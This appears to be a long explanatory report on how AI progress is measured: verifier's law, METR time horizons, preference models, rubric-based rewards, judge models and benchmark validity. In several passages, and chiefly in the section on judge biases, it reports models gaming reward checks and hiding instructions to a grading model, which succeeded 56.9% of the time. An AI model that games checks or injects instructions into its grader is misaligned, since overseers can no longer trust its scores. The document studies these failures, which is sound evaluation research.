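Loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is the easiest signal to compute, but it also missed a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A model that reasons before it answers can solve harder problems without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the graph of these losses. OpenAI changed how its models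 split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the scores, and the test data is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Even a perfectly measured loss is little help in predicting what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers can check the loss in minutes, but they learn which abilities come with it only by testing the finished model on other tasks.

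### The record in mathematics and code

AI's results in 2026 fit Wei's prediction well. AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, although some leading mathematicians object to how companies pursue them. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a proof checker, such as Lean, confirm that every step follows. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls this the purest case of built-in verification, since software accepts or rejects the proof without relying on anyone's opinion. In programming, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

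Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers in which AI systems take part in improving AI. They ranked the signals these systems learn from, with proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and found that stronger signals went with stronger demonstrated improvement. In one study they describe, nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original, which is roughly what one would expect without a reliable check on meaning. However, the ranking is the surveyors' interpretation, and most of the papers were only months old.

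Comparing speeds across fields requires a common unit. METR's is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR uses elsewhere, the chance of success is

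P = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

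In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon for competition maths was doubling about every three months, and the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software about every 20 months. That fits the law, and Karpathy's version even better, because a car on a real road can't start again after a crash. But models that operated a computer by clicking on the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, even though such tasks can have clear end results. Misplaced mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined for one such benchmark. The horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, so checkable results did not guarantee high ability, but they may have helped it improve faster.

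### How wide are the error bars?

In April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

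Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to set up. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In an update to its tests, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Even when software can check whether the model succeeded, people have to work out how hard the task was.

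METR's time horizon trend is more dependable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler added to METR's analysis the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

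A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

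### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that models are improving even on tasks that are hard to score. Easy checking therefore can't be the only reason for progress. On a new and harder set of checkable tasks, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

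Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving both at easily checked tasks and at those that call for judgement, but there is no common scale to show where they are improving faster.

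Some of the progress on hard-to-score work may come from training on easy-to-score work, which Toner calls spillover. She suggests that a model trained on maths likely learns to notice a mistake and go back, and to break a problem into parts. Both habits also help with a legal argument or a travel plan. She says researchers have no principled way to predict how far such habits will transfer. Developers are also extending checks to hard-to-score work, for example by having a judge model mark answers against a rubric. If either approach works well enough, the law could be true of training but of little use for predicting which jobs AI will eventually do well.

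There is also evidence that checkable tasks overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark-based estimates are partly projections from other scores, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. Besides being harder to check than METR's tasks, real work also depends on earlier conversations, other people and familiarity with a particular project. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it.

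### Easier to train, or easier to notice?

Maths and programming have other advantages besides easy checking. The internet has many worked exercises and a lot of public code, so models train on plenty of both before reinforcement learning begins. Toner adds that step-by-step thinking helps in these fields, that success in them impresses people, and that coding tools make money for companies whose own staff know how to program. These advantages could also explain the fast progress in both fields, so that progress is weaker evidence for verifier's law than it first appears.

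Games help separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of abundant human data. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, became better at Go than any human by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero had a reliable check on its play and didn't need human games to copy. But Go is a narrow, closed system, and it's hard to say how much of this applies to language models, which start from human text.

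Another problem is that people mostly measure progress where it is easy to measure. Wei supports his law by observing that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. If researchers rarely build tests of hard-to-check work, a list of solved benchmarks will contain little of it, whether or not models are improving there. METR concedes a similar problem with its comparison of fields, since researchers may tend to publish benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

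A developer could test the training explanation directly by training two copies of the same model on the same programming problems with the same computing power. One copy would be rewarded based on a thorough set of tests, and the other based on a judge model's quick rating of the code. Experts would then evaluate programs from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If they rated the first copy's programs much higher, the difference would be due to the quality of the check, since the data and the subject were identical.

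Researchers could test the other explanation by checking old outputs. Suppose they saved the predictions that models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 made about untried chemical reactions, and a laboratory then ran all the reactions. If the newer models' predictions were much more accurate, the models had been improving in a field that is slow to check, and people had been unable to see it. If they were barely more accurate, the law would look stronger.

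Evidence from maths tentatively favours training as the explanation. Guo and colleagues found that, on the competition problems they studied, models' final answers were right about twice as often as their reasoning was sound. The subject and the available data were the same for both, but only the answers were easy to check. However, this comparison measures performance at one point in time, not improvement, and a sound argument may be harder to produce than a right answer.

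Comparing how fast different fields improve also requires a unit that means the same thing in each of them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such unit exists for AI. An extra point on a benchmark may be a small gain in ability or a large one, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Someone who says that AI is improving faster at algebra than at editing novels has to explain how much improvement in editing equals a given improvement in algebra. It is safer to say that developers have found it easier to produce large, convincing gains in fields where answers are easy to check.

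### Is checking really easier than producing?

Verifier's law assumes that many tasks are easier to check than to do. AI safety researchers disagree about how far this holds, especially when whoever produces the work might benefit from fooling the checker.

Sceptics can point to cases from computer science where producing something is easier than checking it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since a blank one will do, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

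Optimists reply that the checker should demand work that comes with its own evidence and reject everything else, even if that means rejecting some good work. If the producer supplies the two primes along with their product, checking takes a moment. If a program is too complicated for anyone to tell whether it stops, the person who ordered it can ask for a simpler one.

Checking is hard when the checker needs to know that something is absent. A security reviewer has to show that a program has no holes, while an attacker needs to hide only one. A hole is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so one approach is to have other AI systems search for holes and people check what they find. This helps, but when a search finds nothing, people can't tell whether the program is safe or the searchers weren't good enough, so they don't know when to stop. People may also be too confident about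 checking because the jobs they choose to hand over tend to be ones they can check.

For most school maths problems this hardly matters, because the model has little opportunity to pass off a wrong answer as right when there is an answer key. It matters more when a developer wants AI to write security software or to judge whether another model is safe. Training can also create some of the same difficulty without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever passes the check, including errors the check misses.

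### Choosing what to work on

AI research would be a natural place for AI to speed up its own progress, because so much of the work consists of code and measurable results. Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's account, in which AI already does a large share of the work but people still choose most of the directions. They divide the difficulty of choosing into judging whether a result is good and deciding what to evaluate in the first place. Better verifiers might help with the first part, but they can't do the second, because someone has to choose the question before a verifier can check the answer.

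AI scientists, systems that try to carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper, are weak where answers are hard to check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had any reported way of checking that their ideas were new. Running a program is easy, but showing that an idea is new means showing that nobody has published it before.

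Part of research taste may be easier to measure than this suggests, since in the TasteVal study of October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But people had already chosen the eight tasks, so the study did not test how well the model chooses what to work on. If a laboratory has ten promising directions and can fund only one, a success shows that the choice was reasonable, but not whether it was the best, because there are no results from the other nine.

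## How is a matter of judgment turned into a score?

Training requires a score even when there is no answer key. A developer who wants a model to write better legal letters or give safer medical advice can get a score by asking people to compare answers, listing what a good answer contains, giving a judge model a correct answer to compare with, or replacing the question with one that software can check. Each successive method shifts more of the judgment from whoever marks the answers to whoever designed the marking.

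### Choosing the better of two answers

Suppose a law firm wants to know which AI model drafts the best letters to clients. A partner who marks letters out of 100 may give the same letter 70 on Monday and 60 on Thursday. Most people find it easier to say which of two letters is better, and the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns many such choices into scores. If s_A and s_B are the scores of letters A and B, then

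P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two letters with equal scores each win half the time. A letter that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. A computer finds the scores that make people's choices as likely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so the top letter may still be bad if the others are worse.

The formula assumes that a single scale explains everyone's choices. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even if real readers choose differently. If A beats B 60% of the time, the scores are the same whether every reader found the choice close or 60% of readers strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. In the second case, a developer who trains on the scores will please the majority and displease everyone else.

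These scores cover only the letters that people have compared. To score new ones, developers train a preference model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. For each pair a person has judged, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the model's two numbers into the probability that the preferred answer would win. As in pretraining, the loss is −log of that probability. If the model gave the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the numbers were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would correct the model more strongly.

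Once trained on enough comparisons, the preference model can score answers that nobody has read, and reinforcement learning can use those scores as rewards. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to make chatbots behave as people prefer. It is appealing for work that people can recognise as good but can't define, although a model trained too hard on these scores will learn to produce answers that score higher than they should.

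### Breaking quality into criteria

A comparison reveals which answer someone preferred but not why. A rubric is more explicit. It lists weighted criteria, and a person or a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), a unit of chemical amount. But correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first. Five of the rubric's seven criteria are, in shortened form:

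| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the right formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq before giving the lower dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results accurately | 3 |

A doctor might reply, "Give about 150 mEq over four hours, because correcting this too fast is dangerous, then test his blood again." This reply meets the second and third criteria and scores 9/20, or 45%. Another answer meets all five, then adds that the nurse should give the remaining 630 mEq straight afterwards without another blood test. It scores 100%, although following it could cause the overcorrection it warned about. The rubric's other two criteria would not catch this either, because none of the seven covers what happens after four hours.

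HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, uses rubrics on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of its 5,000 conversations came from software and others from people trying to make models fail. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions criteria about which facts to include and about avoiding technical jargon. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, and some subtract points when an answer meets them.

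A judge model, GPT-4.1, then marks the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks agreed with each other. This is a good result, but it is less reassuring if the doctors often disagreed. A good average score can also hide dangerous answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

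### Using a rubric as a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had used answer keys to score answers in maths. Gunjal and colleagues wanted to know whether rubrics could serve the same purpose in medicine. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

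The researchers trained other copies of the small model with three simpler rewards: the judge's rating from 1 to 10 with no guidance, the same kind of rating from a judge that could see the reference answer, and a score based on a fixed list of generic criteria. The best rubric method beat the unguided ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

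The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is in one way better evidence than the gain on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly. This is much less of a concern on GPQA-Diamond because it has an answer key.

In a further experiment, they trained models on one part of HealthBench and tested them on another. This allowed them to compare the physicians' own rubrics with those that models wrote:

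| What the judge had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, with no reference answer behind it | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics that models wrote from a good answer, which matters because physicians' time is expensive.

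The most successful method also dropped the weighted sum. Instead, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but more brittle. A judge that gives an overall rating can at least mark down an answer that meets every criterion but then recommends another 630 mEq, so some of the judgement that rubrics are supposed to remove seems worth keeping.

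Later work has created rubrics without reference answers written for the purpose. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They gave the supporting material to the judge but not to the model being trained. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics it had not trained on. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents, including GSM8K.

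Other developers change the rubric during training, because a model learns nothing from criteria that all its attempts meet. The survey of rubric methods *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 system called AMARIS that does this. AMARIS records which criteria no longer distinguish between the model's answers and which ones the model keeps failing, then uses that record to revise the rubric.

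### Quality that people can't put into words

A rubric can contain only what its author thought of and managed to describe. An experienced lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list what makes it persuasive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having 51 lawyers evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by asking it for different degrees of qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

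The comparisons produced an order close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The rubrics averaged only 0.150, and each rubric evaluation took more than twice as long.

Individual lawyers were much less reliable than the first figure suggests. A single comparison favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. But each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons on each task. If 17 people are each right 67% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Comparisons work well here largely because they combine many weak opinions, so a firm that asked one partner to compare two letters would not get this benefit.

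The better answers also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to judge 300 more pairs in which the worse answer had become the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers, beyond what chance would produce. This association may reflect quality rather than bias, since a careful legal answer covers more exceptions and so takes more words. But a preference model trained on these choices would have trouble distinguishing careful answers from padded ones.

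The rubrics' poor result also has a simpler explanation than unspoken expertise. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline" separates a careless answer from an adequate one, but good and excellent answers both meet it. The rubrics were also not written to measure depth or nuance, so other rubrics might have done better. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in separating good answers from excellent ones as a general weakness of rubrics in training. A sensible compromise might be to remove bad answers with a rubric and rank the rest by comparing them with each other.

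### Who should write the rubric?

One response to these problems is to have experts write a new rubric for every question. Gunjal and colleagues found that their fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for particular questions, because it missed what each question required. A proof in Chen and colleagues' survey also shows that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some goal about which the scores carry no information. A given rubric may still work for its own task, but the proof is a good reason not to use one list for everything.

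The case for experts is strongest where an answer looks better than it is. On the 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs of answers in *RubricBench* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. One pair responds to a programming request that nobody could fully carry out. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model-written rubric checked for things like particular software libraries, so the judge accepted an answer that only looked complete and rejected an honest one with working code.

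A science rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues has a similar flaw. The question is how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric treated the word as real and gave a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that only pointed out the mistake would lose those points.

A bad rubric can make a model's judgments less accurate than having no rubric. In one test that Chen and colleagues report, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a carelessly generated one. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in the human ones, though the model did better when shown rubrics for similar questions. These results seem to conflict with the finding that physicians' rubrics were no better for training. Both can be true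 if what matters is an expert's knowledge, which can come from either the rubric or the reference answer used to write it.

### Marking against a correct answer

A judge model needs less discretion when a question has a right answer, even if that answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the reference answer is "boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene". A program that looks for an exact match would reject "ethanol dissolves far more of it", but a judge model can mark it correct.

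Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that strong models agree closely with human graders when they have a correct answer to compare with. The reward is their judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is right, so a doubtful answer can earn partial credit. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was enough to train a model of the same size that beat one ten times larger by 8.6%.

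A model that has the correct answer can still mark badly when the quality of an argument also matters. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a Polish study of an exam for people who want to hear public-procurement appeals. A judge model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. Training a model on that judge's scores would have done little to correct those errors.

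Judge models also have biases that persist however many answers they mark. When they compare two answers, they tend to favour the longer one, and their choice can depend on which comes first. Developers can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders and calling it a tie if the results conflict. Length is harder to correct for, because some answers are longer for good reason.

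Judges may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a certain test, so they could tell when a judge was wrong. Although GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall, it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The bias mostly remained when they compared programs that were similarly hard to judge.

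On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and one small model gave its own about 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on another benchmark but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics. The lawyers did better with comparisons, so a developer who replaces people with a judge model may also have to reconsider the choice between comparisons and rubrics.

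A model in training could also learn to hide instructions to the judge in its answers. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* reports that such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. Using software is safer for criteria that it can check.

### Asking a question that can be checked

A developer can often avoid the need for a judge by changing the question to one whose answer can be checked. "Make this website faster" can become "make this page load in under 200 milliseconds on this computer without breaking any existing tests". Likewise, "Is this contract safe to sign?" could become "Which clauses let the supplier raise its prices?", with a lawyer's list as the answer key. Marking is then easy because the lawyer has already decided that price rises are what matters, but a model that misses an unlimited liability clause can still get full marks.

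*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives advice on writing such tasks, based on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Bercovich recommends starting with a problem that someone has had to solve at work. He says the instructions should be clear enough that if two experts each wrote a test from them, any solution that passed one test would pass the other.

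The test should check the result and leave the method open. A test that looks for a particular software library will reject correct solutions that don't use it. Test writers often make this mistake by building the test around their own solution. To check for it, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints about the method to the instructions. If an agent still fails with plenty of guidance, the test may be at fault.

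He also warns against making a task hard by making it vague. Some authors start with instructions that work and delete words until models fail, which mostly tests whether a model can guess what the author left out. If adding one sentence makes a very hard task easy, the task was probably weak. Reviewers should be able to solve the task themselves, and some of the best tasks have taken an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours.

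This advice makes tests dependable partly by excluding many kinds of work. Bercovich would reject "make this game more fun" because its grading is subjective. A games company still has to decide whether its game is fun, and might count how many testers choose to play again. Getting that count takes time and real players, and people can also return to a game because it is irritatingly hard to finish.

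### Measuring research taste in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures the last two by how much computing time a researcher needs to make a given amount of progress.

Each of the eight tasks has a fixed problem and a numerical score. In a sample task left out of the test, the researcher selects text for training a small language model in nine languages, and the score is how well that model predicts new text. The researcher, whether a person or an AI model, only describes experiments. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so being a better programmer gives little advantage. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

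The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Twenty-four experts took part, and the best attempt at each task was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

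This score reflects a skill that matters a great deal in AI research. Experiments are expensive, and a researcher who can tell which ones are worth running will make more progress with the same chips. The score is also based on experimental results, so no panel of experts has to vote on it.

The choice of unit greatly affects the measured rate of progress. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared final scores, ignoring how quickly researchers reached them, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

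Both can be true because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose the expert gets 90% of the way in ten hours and spends another 30 hours on the last 10%. A model that is slightly better throughout might match the expert's 40-hour result in 15 hours. Its final score would be only a little higher than the expert's, but its compute multiplier would be about 2.7. The choice of measure affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into one model of AI progress, the probability that improvements in taste alone would keep speeding up AI research rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation.

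TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied a clean measure of success, which researchers at the frontier usually have to invent. To see how much this measure helped, they hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had been able to see the scoring rule. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the models' apparent taste depends on someone else having found the proxy.

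The models also had trouble telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Another model classified 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. It found none among the human submissions either, so these tasks may offer little room or reward for invention.

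### When the experts disagree

Other measures of research taste give different answers. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, measures taste by how quickly papers gather citations, which favours improvements that many other researchers can reuse. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that letting models reason for longer did not improve their taste, whereas in TasteVal more reasoning was associated with higher multipliers. These measures may not be measuring the same ability.

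The most direct approach is to ask experts which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score model-written research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance, although it had roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks before the scoring rule was hidden. Running efficient experiments towards a known target seems to be a different skill from judging which target to pursue.

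Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Some had misread a proposal, which a conversation could fix. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences, and to 77% when they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Each step made the answer key more reliable but also removed proposals that good researchers disagree about, which are the ones a laboratory most needs advice on.

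## Do benchmark scores measure what they are said to measure?

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. If a music school ranked its singers by how long they could hold a note, the order would be much the same every week but a poor guide to who sings well. The ranking would lack construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for qualities that nobody can check directly, such as personality. AI researchers have the same difficulty measuring reasoning and safety.

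### How to check what a score means

A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which give language models more trouble. A developer who used the AIME to measure "mathematical ability" would leave out arithmetic that is hard to do by hand, perhaps without noticing.

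A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing. Scores can fail to agree, as when two tests of paid work ranked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in opposite orders. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index contains freelance projects such as architecture, video and web apps. According to Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on GDPval and Fable 5 scored 78.6%. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of the freelance projects and Opus 4.8 on only 8.3%.

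The two tests rank the models in opposite orders and give very different impressions of how much paid work AI can do. Both may be accurate about their own tasks, since the freelance projects include much more design and animation. But anyone who treats either score as a measure of "economically valuable work" in general will be misled about some of that work.

A score should also be unaffected by skills the test is not about. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which organizes data with brackets and labels. A model that knows the answer but misplaces a bracket may get no credit. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model try again, so that researchers can tell a formatting mistake from a wrong answer.

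Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a model's later performance in the setting people care about. Suppose a hospital picks the model with the higher score on a medical licensing exam. The exam has predictive validity for the hospital if models with higher scores also give its doctors better help. Evidence of predictive validity is usually the most expensive kind to collect, because somebody has to use the models for real work and measure the results.

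### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often benchmark developers check whether their scores measure what they are said to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from recent years and none later than 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Then 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about each paper.

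About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query in response to a request in plain English, while 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the test. One benchmark, for example, is meant to measure "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, by having models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes.

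Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This matters a lot for small benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 80% on a 200-question test and another scores 76%. If the models were equally good and their errors were independent, a gap of at least four points would still appear about a third of the time. Comparing their answers question by question would often give a clearer result, because both are tested on the same hard questions. Readers can't do that if they see only the two percentages.

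Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity. The standard was fairly low, since authors could meet it by, for instance, suggesting that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones had. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and about a third compared the results with those of similar benchmarks.

These percentages have their own measurement problems. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers can easily differ on whether a definition is contested, so 47.8% is a rough figure. They can more easily see whether a paper contains a statistical test, so the 16% is probably more reliable. The review also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every large developer reports, so it is a better guide to how researchers build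 benchmarks than to the scores most people see.

### Work that depends on other people

A benchmark can use a real task and still leave out what makes that task hard in the workplace. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) describes a human resources employee who has to work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. Calculating the dates may be trivial, but the rules could be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees. Some of these sources conflict, some of the information is confidential, and there is a deadline, so it matters whom the employee asks first.

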